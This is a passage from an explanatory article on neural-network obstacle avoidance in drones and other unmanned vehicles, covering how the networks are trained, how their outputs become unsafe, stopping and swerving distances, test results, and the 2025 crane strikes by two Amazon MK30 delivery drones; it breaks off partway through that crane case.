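# Deep neural networks for obstacle avoidance in unmanned vehicles, and the safety case they need

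## What does a neural network do when an unmanned vehicle avoids obstacles?

An unmanned vehicle is a drone, car, boat or underwater vehicle that moves without anyone on board steering it. Examples include delivery drones such as Amazon's MK30, driverless taxis and survey boats. All of them have to keep clear of trees, wires, people and other vehicles. Engineers divide that task into encounters, which are single occasions when an obstacle lies on or near the vehicle's path and the vehicle has to avoid it. A hazard is a state of the vehicle that can lead to harm, such as flying towards an obstacle that its sensors have not detected.

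Engineers have traditionally written obstacle-avoidance software by hand, in stages: one program builds a map from the sensor readings, another plans a path through the map, and a controller steers along the path. Many now replace one or more of these stages with a deep neural network, a function with many layers of adjustable numbers. Training on examples sets these numbers, which take the place of written rules. Speed is a major reason for the change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe*, flew a staged planner through simulated forests of four densities, 25 runs in each. At 3 m/s the planner completed at least 23 runs in every forest. At 12 m/s it completed between 0 and 9, because the drone covered too much ground before each new plan was ready. Their own network completed 22 to 24.

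A neural network has no rules that people can read. Before people rely on an unmanned vehicle that uses one to avoid obstacles, its developer therefore needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

### How training sets the numbers

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple fixed function (a common one turns negative values into zero). In symbols, a layer computes σ(Wh + b), where h is the incoming list, W and b hold the weights, and σ is the fixed function. The last layer's result is the network's output, which may be a distance, a steering command or a score. A network that flies a drone can be small. The one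 trained for cluttered spaces in *ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) has about 2.2 million weights and fits on a low-power single-board computer.

The weights start out random and the outputs useless. Training corrects the weights in many small steps. *Obstacle Avoidance Using a Monocular Camera* (Hatch, Mern and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes an early camera-based system, built and tested only in simulation. One of its networks estimated distance from a single image. The researchers collected 14,048 images, each with a map of the true distances, and trained the network on nine tenths of them. For each image, the network produced its own distance map, a formula called the loss measured the error, and the training program shifted every weight slightly in the direction that reduced the loss. The update rule is θ ← θ − γ∇L, where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and γ for a small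 step size.

Steering has no such set of correct answers to learn from, so Hatch and colleagues trained a separate network on rewards. The drone earned points for forward progress and lost a fixed number for a crash, and over roughly a million steps of trial and error, the training program favoured the actions that had earned the most points. The drone still crashed in 17.7% of test runs. When the researchers raised the crash penalty from 20 to 30 and then to 40, training further each time, the crash rate rose to 18% and then 18.5%, and at the highest penalty the share of completed runs fell from about 80% to 60%. An engineer could widen the clearance in a written rule by editing one number, but has to train the network again to find out how a changed reward affects its steering.

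A newer method, described in *Back to Newton's Laws* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), avoids most of the trial and error by using a simulator written so that the training program can calculate how each weight affects a whole flight. Each round simulates 64 ten-second flights and adds up penalties for missing the target speed, closing fast on nearby obstacles and jerky control. The program then works back through the simulated physics to calculate how each weight affected the total. The method needed about a tenth of the simulated experience that a standard reward-based method did.

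In all these cases the engineer chooses the examples, the simulated scenes and the loss, and the behaviour follows from them, without any code written specifically about trees. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 47 drone and computing experts, describes this as a break with the long-standing practice of assembling systems on the assumption that components are predictable and have well-defined interfaces.

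### Perception: from images to obstacle positions

A network used for perception turns images or range readings into obstacle positions, and conventional software plans the response. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built so that small drones could avoid other aircraft using only cameras. Eight times a second, it takes pairs of consecutive greyscale frames from two cameras. One network aligns the two frames to cancel the drone's own motion, so that a moving speck stands out from the background. Another marks likely aircraft and outputs each one's position in the image, size and estimated distance. A smaller network then examines a crop around each candidate and discards those that are not aircraft.

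The steps after that are conventional. Filters smooth the aircraft's position over time, and a controller changes the planned speed or heading only if safe separation is at risk. The team flew about 80 hours of tests, with the two aircraft closing at up to 144 km/h.

Because the network outputs a physical quantity, an engineer can check it against a recorded track of the other aircraft and count missed detections (an obstacle is there and the network does not report it) and false alarms (the network reports one that is not there). Kapoor and colleagues found through this kind of check that their distance estimates were noisier than their direction estimates, so they gave each its own filter. Direction follows from where the aircraft appears in the image, while the network estimates distance from a single camera. The engineer can also review the controller's assumptions that the other aircraft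 holds its speed and course and does not react.

Separating perception from steering also helps with diagnosis. In *AsterNav* (2026), a drone navigates in darkness and steers as if obstacles pushed it away. Its failed flights came from badly tuned steering parameters. But engineers still cannot inspect a perception network to find out why it missed a particular aircraft in a particular frame.

### End to end: from sensor data to steering commands

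An end-to-end network turns sensor data into control commands in one pass. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) give their network a depth image of 100 by 60 points, each holding a distance. It also receives the drone's velocity, attitude and previous command, and the position of the goal. A hundred times a second, it returns a thrust and three angles (roll, pitch and yaw), which an ordinary flight controller converts into motor speeds. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,000 simulated drones at once, in 16 computer-generated scenes.

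The real flights used a 15 m indoor course with four levels of clutter, flown ten times at each of three speeds. Every flight succeeded in the two easier layouts. In the two hardest, the drone succeeded in 90% and 80% of flights at 7 m/s and failed once at 5 m/s. In harsher simulated tests, with 160 runs at each speed in unfamiliar scenes, the success rate fell from 97% at 3 m/s to 74% at 7 m/s and 57% at 9 m/s.

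These results come from a network combined with a conventional safety filter, which checks each command against the nearest obstacle point and alters it if the drone would come too close. In a separate set of simulated scenes at 7 m/s, the network succeeded in 52% of runs without the filter and 75% with it. The network of Li and colleagues has no such filter and converts a depth image directly into thrust and turn rates. It has flown a drone through real forest at up to 7.5 m/s, though Li and colleagues report no success rate for those flights. They say a network of this type cannot plan a route out of a maze and recommend pairing it with a planner that sets the general direction.

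An engineer can inspect much less of an end-to-end network. If the drone hits a pole, the log holds the depth image and the thrust command, but no record of whether the network detected the pole. One partial remedy is to draw heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the output. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *GaussFly*, whose network flies from an ordinary colour camera, and the regions lay mostly over obstacles and the goal. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how the network will respond to the next image.

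Networks in all these roles operate in closed loop, meaning that each output moves the vehicle and so changes what the network sees next. The effect is clearest in end-to-end flight, because a drone must tilt to brake, and its camera tilts with it. When Li and colleagues flew the earlier network from *Back to Newton's Laws* in a dense forest, the drone pitched up and down so strongly that its camera kept pointing at the ground, and the drone crashed. A test on recorded images would not have revealed this problem, because the network's outputs do not affect what those images show.

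### Decision: from a description of the encounter to a manoeuvre

In the decision role, other software has already found the obstacle, and the network picks the response. The best-known examples are the ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance networks, which take only a handful of numbers about the other aircraft as input. *OmniRisk* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for a drone, with a richer input. A laser scanner and conventional tracking software produce a panoramic grid that records the distance to the nearest surface in each direction and the velocity of anything moving there. The network uses this grid to score 36 candidate manoeuvres, covering 12 compass directions and three elevations. The drone discards any that exceed its speed or acceleration limits, weighs the scores against progress to the goal and smoothness, and flies the best, choosing again 20 times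 a second.

The training examples came from simulation, where the exact geometry is known. For every candidate, the researchers computed the clearance from fixed obstacles and a risk from moving ones, weighting approaching objects more heavily than receding ones. The network then learned to reproduce those values from the grid alone. The slow calculation is therefore done during training instead of in flight, and the time to score the candidates no longer depends on how many objects are in the air.

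For an engineer, this is probably the most convenient of the three roles. The log shows all 36 scores, including the runner-up and how far behind it was. In simulation, the engineer can also recompute the true risk and compare it with the scores. If the network takes only a few input numbers, the engineer can plot the chosen manoeuvre across the whole range of encounters. The weak point is the data the network receives. In *OmniRisk*, an object enters the grid with zero velocity until the tracker confirms that it is moving, so until then the network scores a thrown ball as if it were stationary.

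### How much warning the vehicle needs

None of this helps if the obstacle comes to light too late. A vehicle that avoids a collision by stopping needs a warning distance of

D = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay between the moment the obstacle becomes detectable and the moment the brakes act, and a the deceleration. Take a drone at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a delay of 0.2 s and braking of 5 m/s². It travels 15 × 0.2 = 3 m before it begins to slow and another 225/10 = 22.5 m while slowing, so it needs 25.5 m. Other speeds and delays, with the same braking, give the following distances.

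| Speed | 0.1 s delay | 0.2 s delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3 m | 3.5 m | 5 m | 7.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 11 m | 12 m | 15 m | 20 m |
| 15 m/s | 24 m | 25.5 m | 30 m | 37.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 42 m | 44 m | 50 m | 60 m |

Speed affects stopping distance more than delay does, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With a 0.2 s delay, going from 10 to 20 m/s raises the stopping distance from 12 m to 44 m. Delays still add up. A detector that runs eight times a second and needs four frames to confirm an object takes half a second to do so. Weak brakes can matter more than either speed or delay. A boat at 5 m/s that slows at only 0.25 m/s² needs 51 m to stop.

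The 25.5 m must be a distance at which the vehicle always detects the obstacle, which is usually shorter than its maximum detection range. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) states the condition this way and subtracts the distance the vehicle travels while its computer is still processing. The sensors on small research drones have a much shorter range than 25.5 m. The depth camera in *PILOT* (2026), a common model, has a range of about 7 m. With a 0.2 s delay and 5 m/s² braking, the formula gives a top speed of 7.4 m/s for that range.

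Yet Zhang, Hu and colleagues flew through a forest at 20 m/s with the same model of camera. Their drone is very agile, with motors that can lift 3.6 times its weight, and it can go round a tree instead of stopping in front of it. Swerving follows a different budget, which Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, derive for a head-on approach:

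D = R + v·(t + √(2R/a))

Here R is the smallest safe distance between the centres of the vehicle and the obstacle, a is the sideways acceleration, and v is the closing speed. With R = 0.8 m and the earlier values for the rest, the drone needs 0.57 s to move aside and 12.3 m of warning, less than half the stopping distance. The gap widens with speed because the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to v. At 30 m/s, swerving takes 24 m and stopping takes 96 m, but at 5 m/s stopping takes less distance than swerving. The swerve calculation assumes a narrow obstacle with free space beside it, so it does not apply to a wall.

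If the obstacle is moving, its speed also matters. At the 144 km/h of the *ViSafe* tests, two aircraft get 5 m closer between processed frames. Mandaokar and Rinner timed the response of a drone that dodges thrown balls. It took 75 ms from first detection to the avoidance command, of which about 14 ms was computing and most of the rest was waiting for enough readings to trigger the manoeuvre. The manoeuvre itself took 330 ms. Their drone detects the ball with radar and a clustering method, without a neural network. They conclude that detection range, how well the drone estimates the obstacle's velocity, and the drone's agility limit safe speed more than sensing delay does. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) had earlier used the sensing range, the camera's frame interval and the processing time to calculate a maximum speed for each navigation method it tested.

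### How well learned avoidance performs now

Real flights in 2026 mostly succeed, but they fail at rates that would be alarming in regular service. The table also includes a small onboard network from *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026). The network works from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of whole pictures.

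| Source | Conditions | Real flights | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Lei and colleagues | End to end with safety filter, 7 m/s, two most cluttered layouts | 10 per layout | 90% and 80% |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Colour camera, at most 1.5 m/s | 20 per room | 80% in the room used for training, 65% in a new one |
| *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation* | Event camera, three laboratory courses | 17 | 14 flights |
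| He and colleagues | Choice among 36 manoeuvres | 50 per setting | Lowest results 86% indoors, 82% outdoors |
| *AsterNav* | Perception network in darkness, indoors and in forest | 45 | 43 flights |

The courses and the definitions of success differ between rows, so the rows do not form a ranking. *AsterNav* counts flights without a collision as successes, while *GaussFly* requires the drone to end within half a metre of its goal.

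Two teams independently tested the network from *Back to Newton's Laws*, and its success rate depended heavily on the course. At a target speed of 9 m/s, it completed 22 to 25 of 25 runs in each of the simulated forests of Li and colleagues, but only 51% of runs in the scenes of Zhang, Lei and colleagues, which contain leaning cylinders, frames and thin poles. Both results are valid, but a success rate carries over to service only if the conditions there match those of the test. Engineers therefore write down an operational design domain, which states the conditions (place, weather, light, speed, kinds of obstacle) in which they mean the vehicle to operate.

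A neural network avoids obstacles less reliably outside its training conditions, even when the change looks modest. The baseline network in *ClearNav* had a success rate of about 99% in new scenes of the kind it had trained on, but 90.3% over 2,304 flights in 18 simulated scenarios with unfamiliar layouts, densities and speeds. Azad and colleagues attributed most of the collisions to the drone moving in directions its camera did not cover. They changed the training to penalise sideways flight, a camera turned away from the direction of travel, and speed close to obstacles, and the success rate rose to 97.1%. That is still about one failure in 34 flights, though few delivery routes run through clutter this dense.

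## How do a network's outputs become unsafe?

A network's output becomes unsafe when acting on it can put the vehicle in a hazardous situation. Networks make small errors all the time, and most do no harm. For example, if the network draws a tree slightly too wide, the drone still goes round it. More dangerously, the network can miss an obstacle, report the wrong position or distance, raise a false alarm that triggers a dangerous manoeuvre, answer too late, or give answers that flicker from frame to frame. The consequences of these errors depend on the network's role in the vehicle.

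| Unsafe output | Perception | End to end | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | The planner treats the path as clear | The drone flies straight on, and the log does not show why | The fault lies in the tracking software, and the network scores an incomplete picture |
| Wrong position or distance | The vehicle brakes late or turns the wrong way | The turn is too small or too late | The network picks a good manoeuvre for a different encounter |
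| False alarm | Needless braking or swerving | The same, with no false object in the log | A needless manoeuvre, possibly towards real traffic |
| Late output | Uses up warning distance | Can destabilise the flight itself | The manoeuvre suits positions that have since changed |
| Flicker | Delays confirmation of the obstacle | Jerky commands, which also swing the camera | Switching between left and right without completing either turn |

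Missed detections matter most for a perception network, because a planner cannot avoid an obstacle missing from its input. A decision network depends more on the positions it receives. An end-to-end network is the most sensitive to late or flickering outputs, because the commands that avoid obstacles also keep the drone level.

Distance estimates from a single camera are easily wrong because they rely largely on apparent size. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a drone half a metre wide and 100 m away appears 5 pixels wide. An error of one pixel in that width changes the estimated distance to 83 m or 125 m.

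False alarms are dangerous because braking and swerving carry risks, and attempts to reduce missed detections can cause more false alarms. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) added artificial fog to videos of flying drones, then cleaned the frames with a haze-removing network. The cleaning usually helped detectors trained on clear images. On one clip in the heaviest fog, however, their largest detector reported nothing before the cleaning, and afterwards its error count implied at least 58 false boxes for every 100 true sightings.

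Flicker, where a detector misses an obstacle in some frames, delays confirmation that the obstacle is there. Confirming an obstacle from four frames in a row, at eight frames a second, takes half a second if the detector never misses. If it finds the obstacle in 70% of frames, with the misses falling at random, confirmation takes 10.5 frames on average, or 1.3 s. At 15 m/s, the drone travels 12 m in the extra 0.8 s, nearly half of the 25.5 m it needs to stop.

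### Late answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LNN-Fly*, measured the effect of late laser scans in simulated flights at 4 m/s among obstacles about a metre apart. One of the networks they tested, trained at 30 steps a second, was an LSTM, a common type that carries a memory from step to step and assumes the steps are evenly spaced. It completed all 20 flights with a new scan at every step, 14 with a new scan every third step, and 11 with a new scan every fifth step, when the drone covered 0.67 m between scans.

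Slowing the network itself had little effect at first and then a severe one. With fresh scans, the LSTM completed 20 flights at 10 steps a second, 15 at eight, and none at five. Huang and colleagues' network, which receives the true time since its previous step as an input, completed 12 of 20 at five steps a second. When they fixed that input at its training value, it completed 5. Some of the failures therefore came from the network's built-in assumption about timing, not only from old data.

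Computing time also varies in flight. On the drone's onboard computer, the network typically took 2.6 ms of the 33 ms available per step, but about one run in twenty took more than 27 ms. All 20 real indoor flights, at 2 m/s, still succeeded.

Lateness can also cause false alarms. In *NanoCockpit* (2026), a network estimates the probability of a collision, and the drone brakes when the estimate passes a threshold. At 5 frames a second, the threshold has to be lower than at 30 for the drone to stop in time. The lower threshold makes the drone more likely to brake when nothing is there.

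### Fog, glare and unfamiliar obstacles

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the network's training examples, and good test results are weak evidence of how the network will handle it. To measure the effect of fog, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, trained a widely used detector on clear-sky video of small drones filmed from the ground. They then added artificial fog to the test frames at ten densities and changed nothing else. The detector found 92% of the drones in clear air but only 38% at the third-lightest fog density. The boxes it still drew were about as accurately placed as before, overlapping the true ones by roughly 75% on average.

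Levy Birkental and colleagues also used average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding the drone and placing the box well. It fell from 0.57 in clear air to 0.19 at half the maximum fog density and 0.02 at the maximum, so most of the loss came in the lighter fog. A straight line between the clear-air and densest-fog scores would give 0.29 at half density, so testing only on one clear day and one very foggy day would make performance in between look better than it is.

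Adding foggy images to the training set raised the score at the fifth fog density from 0.09 to 0.41, but the score reached only 0.09 in the densest fog and dropped to 0.52 in clear air. The exact figures depend on the artificial fog, which was thickest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones appeared. With evenly spread fog, the original detector scored higher at every density, though its score still fell fastest across the lightest densities.

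Glare also removes contrast. Pixels saturated by the sun all hold the same maximum value, so a small obstacle in front of the sun may not show up in the image. The night flights in *AsterNav* showed that darkness is less of a problem for a network built for it, but a network trained only on daylight images is not prepared for the dark.

An obstacle can also be unfamiliar in the way it moves. Azad and colleagues trained their networks on stationary obstacles, then tested each in 264 simulated flights among moving ones. The baseline network collided in 36% of these flights, compared with 8% in unfamiliar static scenes. When obstacles crossed the drone's path, its success rate fell unevenly from 83% at an obstacle speed of 1 m/s to 38% at 5 m/s. The improved network collided in 26% of its flights, but the difference from the baseline could be due to chance. The baseline's 99% success in familiar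 scenes, cited earlier, came from an empty walled arena, so part of its fall to 90% in new scenes reflects the added clutter rather than unfamiliarity.

### Wires, glass and blank walls

An object of width w at distance D covers f·w/D pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a 5 mm cable at 25.5 m covers

1,000 × 0.005 / 25.5 ≈ 0.2 of a pixel.

The cable covers a fifth of the pixel and sky covers the rest, so even a black cable darkens the pixel by only a fifth. Many detectors also shrink the image before processing it. The detector in the fog experiment reduced frames from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, which would leave the cable 0.07 of a pixel wide.

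The table repeats the calculation for other thin objects. The string and the steel wire are test objects from *Skyshield* (2025), a study of thin-obstacle detection, and the rope is from *AsterNav*. The last column gives the highest speed from which a drone can stop within the one-pixel distance, given a 0.2 s delay and braking of 5 m/s².

| Object | Width at 25.5 m | Distance at which it covers one pixel | Highest speed |
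|---|---|---|---|
| Kite string, 0.33 mm | 0.01 pixel | 0.33 m | 1.1 m/s |
| Steel wire, 0.86 mm | 0.03 pixel | 0.86 m | 2.1 m/s |
| Cable, 5 mm | 0.2 pixel | 5 m | 6.1 m/s |
| Rope, 6.35 mm | 0.25 pixel | 6.35 m | 7.0 m/s |
| Pole, 20 mm | 0.8 pixel | 20 m | 13.2 m/s |

A network can detect a wire that appears less than one pixel wide by combining faint evidence from the hundreds of pixels along its length. The drone in *AsterNav* completed 14 of 15 runs in darkness through a scene that included the rope. Still, *UCorr* (2025), which presents a wire-detecting network, describes existing drone systems as unable to detect power lines and cables reliably. Thin objects are also hard to detect with ultrasound, because they return weak echoes. In *Saranga* (2026), an ultrasound-guided drone that used a network to clean up the echoes completed 17 of 21 trials among poles and strips 1.5 to 6 cm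 thick.

Glass causes a different error because light passes through it, so a depth camera measures whatever stands behind the pane or returns nothing. The 2025 study *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* describes a test with a glass door in a corridor. A standard mapping system left a hole in the map where the glass was, and the planner chose the fastest route, which went straight through the glass. The researchers did not let the drone fly that route.

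The way software handles missing readings can make this worse. Azad and colleagues' network receives them as the maximum distance, meaning free space. That is reasonable for open sky, which also returns nothing, but it gives a clean pane of glass the same value. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025) describes a purpose-built glass detector that searches depth images for the speckle that glass reflects and uses sonar to filter out the background. The detector's performance dropped significantly when objects stood close behind the panes.

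Paired cameras find depth by matching details between two pictures, so they have trouble with blank walls and other surfaces that have no texture to match.

### Blind spots

Sometimes no sensor detects the obstacle. In *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors*, Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar (2026) flew a palm-sized drone whose sensors pointed forward, left and right. The drone moved forward at a constant speed, and the network controlled only how fast it turned. In crowded simulated arenas, it succeeded in 94% of runs in a small space and 83% in a large one.

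The real arena measured 1.6 by 2 m. When it held four thin posts, the drone hit a post in one of three flights. The range sensor sits between two propellers, and the post stood in the gap between the sensor's narrow beam and the propeller tips. For the next flight, the researchers moved the goal slightly. The drone turned more sharply, its right-hand sensor detected the edge of the same post, and the drone flew past. Retraining the network on the same three readings would not reliably prevent the collision, because the readings contained no sign of the post.

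The drone flew that test without the weaving motion that Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar developed to sweep the beams over a wider area. In simulation, weaving had raised the success rate from 88% to 94% in the small arena and from 79% to 83% in the large one. It might have prevented the collision, but they don't report repeating the flight with it. They nevertheless state in their abstract that the real flights had no collisions, so anyone using the result as safety evidence needs to read the individual runs.

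Training can encourage a drone to fly into its blind spots. Azad and colleagues' simulator penalises closeness to obstacles in every direction, but the drone's camera covers only 89 degrees. The network can therefore learn manoeuvres that depend on clearances it cannot sense in flight.

### From simulation to real flight

A simulator simplifies surfaces, sensor noise, airflow and timing, and a network can come to depend on any of those simplifications. Azad and colleagues' baseline mostly succeeded in simulation but failed on their real test course, where it flew too wide and grazed or hit the net at the side.

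The network in *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* succeeded in all 5 real flights among plain poles, but in only 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 in the two arenas with plants, screens and towers of blocks. Its performance had fallen similarly with such objects in a separate simulator, so the shapes probably account for some of the drop, and the move to real hardware for less. With so few flights per arena, chance could also explain the drop.

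Real flights can also go better than simulated ones. The network in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) succeeded in 86% of simulated runs, then completed 20 real flights, 589 m in all, without a collision. If each real flight had also had an 86% chance of success, the chance of all 20 succeeding would have been about one in twenty. The real routes were probably easier, since the simulated ones included a maze-like mine where the network had trouble turning back.

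### Confident errors and learned shortcuts

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each box. The network computes a raw number z and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts z only on the training examples, so z may be large even for an unfamiliar input. In a simple network, doubling the contrast of a picture can roughly double z. If z rises from 3 to 6, the score rises from 0.95 to 0.998, although the picture contains no new evidence.

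In Levy Birkental and colleagues' fog experiment, a detector trained on foggy images gave many of its correct detections a confidence near 0.8 at every fog density, including the densest, where its average precision was 0.09. Someone monitoring only those scores in flight would not learn that the detector was missing most of the drones, because the detector gives no score to a drone it misses.

Wrong predictions can delay a manoeuvre until it is too late. In *SIGN* (2025), a drone slows down and turns when a network predicts a likely collision. The drone failed in 3 of 90 simulated flights, mainly because wrong predictions delayed its avoidance manoeuvre.

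Another cause is the shortcut, a feature that occurs with the right answer in the training data but need not occur with it elsewhere. In the fog experiment's drone videos, for example, the operators kept the camera pointed at the drone, so it is usually near the middle of the picture. A network could learn to favour the middle, and ordinary test videos would not expose this, because the operators filmed them in the same way. An engineer can check for this shortcut by moving the drone to the edge of the picture.

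In the same experiment, the detector appears to have learned details specific to its training videos. It scored 0.70 on new clips from those videos and 0.57 on separate videos, even though the drones in the separate videos were slightly larger on average. Other differences between the videos may explain part of the gap.

### Deceptive patterns and faulty hardware

People can also cause errors on purpose. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) lists perception as one of four parts of a small drone that attackers can exploit, along with communication, navigation and software. A pattern placed on an object can make a network miss the object, report something that isn't there or misjudge its distance, even when a person sees only an odd decoration. Random testing is unlikely to reveal this weakness because an attacker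 chooses the pattern for its effect. The pattern also stays in view as the vehicle approaches, so the error can last for the whole encounter.

Hardware faults can make a network's outputs unsafe even without an attacker. The onboard network in *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation* occupies 1.2 MB and stores its weights as 8-bit integers, each with 256 possible values. A memory fault that flips the lowest bit of a weight changes its value by one step, while a flip of the highest bit changes it by 128 steps, half the full range. Many such faults would have little effect because the network sums over thousands of weights, but some could change a detection or a command.

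Sensors also fail, and the consequences can depend on when they do. *Avis* (2021) describes a tool that injects sensor faults at different moments in simulated flights. The tool found ten previously unknown bugs in two open-source autopilots, including one that led to a crash and one that made the drone fly away. These bugs were in conventional flight software, but they could also affect a drone with a neural network, because the network's commands pass through the same kind of autopilot.

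### Why ten frames are not ten chances

If misses were independent from frame to frame, a network that misses an obstacle in 10% of frames would almost certainly detect it within ten frames, because the probability of ten misses in a row would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so they are not independent. A drone flying at 15 m/s and taking eight frames a second moves 1.9 m between frames, which enlarges the image of an obstacle 25.5 m away by only 8%. On a straight collision course, the obstacle also stays in the same place in the image. The fog, the light and the thickness of the wire hardly change either, so whatever caused the first miss is usually still present in the next frame.

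Suppose that in 5% of encounters some lasting condition makes the network miss every frame, and that in the other 95% it misses 5.3% of frames at random. Its overall miss rate is again 10%, but the probability of ten misses in a row is now 5%, about 500 million times higher than if misses were independent. An engineer can't distinguish the two cases by the miss rate per frame and has to count whole encounters instead.

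Pouladi and colleagues combined three sizes of detector, all trained on clear images, with software that links detections into tracks. The tracking score is 1 when there are no errors. On one clip, the three systems scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.89 in clear air, but all scored 0.00 in the heaviest fog, with no correct matches in the whole clip. On another clip with the same fog setting, they scored between 0.16 and 0.25. The tracking software could not help on the first clip because it had no correct detections to link.

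Using a larger detector did not help either, since all three detectors failed on the same clip. Training with fog in half of the images did help, raising the scores on that clip in the heaviest fog to between 0.37 and 0.58.

### How a small error grows

Errors can also build up through the vehicle's own movement. Let x be a drone's sideways distance from a safe path. At each step the network adds a small error e and also changes the existing offset by a fraction g:

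next x = (1 + g)·x + e

In this example, the network's error e moves the vehicle 1 cm off course at each step, with ten steps a second. If the network also corrects a tenth of the offset at each step (g = −0.1), the offset levels off at 10 cm. If the view from the wrong position instead leads the network to increase the offset by a tenth at each step (g = +0.1), the offset reaches 1.6 m after three seconds. Recorded images would reveal e, which is the same in both cases, but not g.

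*Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) describes a flight test that ended in a gradual failure. The network had a high success rate in corridors, an office and a street. But in a narrow tunnel with a stationary obstacle, the drone got stuck near the obstacle, drifted slowly towards it and crashed.

### What automated searches have found

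Random test flights seldom produce the arrangement of obstacles that causes a failure, so researchers have automated the search. In a competition held since 2024, programs place boxes in a simulated arena so that a drone passes within 1.5 m of them, which the rules define as dangerously close. The drone runs PX4-Avoidance, an open-source system that uses cameras. According to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025), its planner is conventional, so the results are not evidence about neural networks. The method could test a network with little change, since it needs only the obstacle layout and the resulting flight path.

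A single simulated flight can take several minutes. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) reduced the number needed by training a small neural network to predict how close the drone would come to two boxes. They first simulated 2,716 random layouts, and in 265 (10%) the drone came within 1.5 m of a box. Their program then generated many new layouts and simulated only those with a small predicted clearance. In 900 such simulations over three routes, the drone came too close in 375 (42%) and failed to finish within 500 seconds in another 73.

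The simulator does not repeat a flight exactly, so Shrinah and colleagues flew the 60 highest-scoring layouts from one set of searches three times each. Judged by average clearance, 58 were still dangerous. The predictions that guided the search were much less accurate, with typical errors of 0.7 to 1.5 m on the competition routes, but they only had to identify promising layouts.

The 10% and 42% figures are not failure rates in service, because the random layouts came from a generator designed to produce varied and awkward scenes, the guided search selected for danger, and a pass at 1.4 m counts as a hit even though nothing touched. The 375 hits may also include many versions of the same problem. In the 2026 comparison, Shrinah and colleagues' layouts were the most varied of any entrant's, but the resulting flight paths were among the least varied.

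## What have collisions of deployed vehicles shown?

Most of the failures described so far happened in simulators, laboratories and recorded videos, where researchers could repeat a run and change one thing at a time. After a collision in service, investigators have only one event, whatever data survived it, and accounts from people with something at stake. The fault may lie in the network that interprets the sensor data, but it may also lie in a sensor, the map used to plan the route, the planner that chooses the response, or a procedure that people on the ground follow.

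The fullest public accounts of collisions in the United States come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can determine their probable cause. It does not investigate every drone collision, and for some the public record is little more than a witness's video and a company statement. Several of the best-documented cases involve Amazon's MK30 delivery drone. *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision for Environmental Assessment* (2026), from the drone regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists the MK30's weight as about 78 lb (35 kg) and its top cruising speed as 73 mph (117 km/h).

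### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones on commercial flights hit the same stationary crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports, an independent website, republishes the NTSB's text on both strikes. The times come from three sources.

| Time | Event | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a job site | Crane operator |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstructions | Amazon |
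| 07:30 to 08:00 | The crane goes up | Crane operator |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre | Flight data |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 ft (46 m) west of the crane, at about 200 ft (61 m) above ground | Flight data |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves | Flight data |
| 09:58:04 | It starts to descend from about 200 ft | Flight data |
| 09:58:08 | Its data stop at about 60 ft (18 m), some 160 ft (49 m) east of the crane | Flight data |

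The planned route ran at about 200 ft. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 ft and that the drones struck it at 150 to 165 ft, which does not quite match the flight data. The difference hardly matters for safety, because a drone flying at exactly 200 ft would have cleared the tip by only 3 ft. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says it is unclear whether the second drone descended before or after the impact. The descent probably came after, because the drone was heading east, its last recorded position was beyond the crane, and it lost about 145 ft in four seconds.

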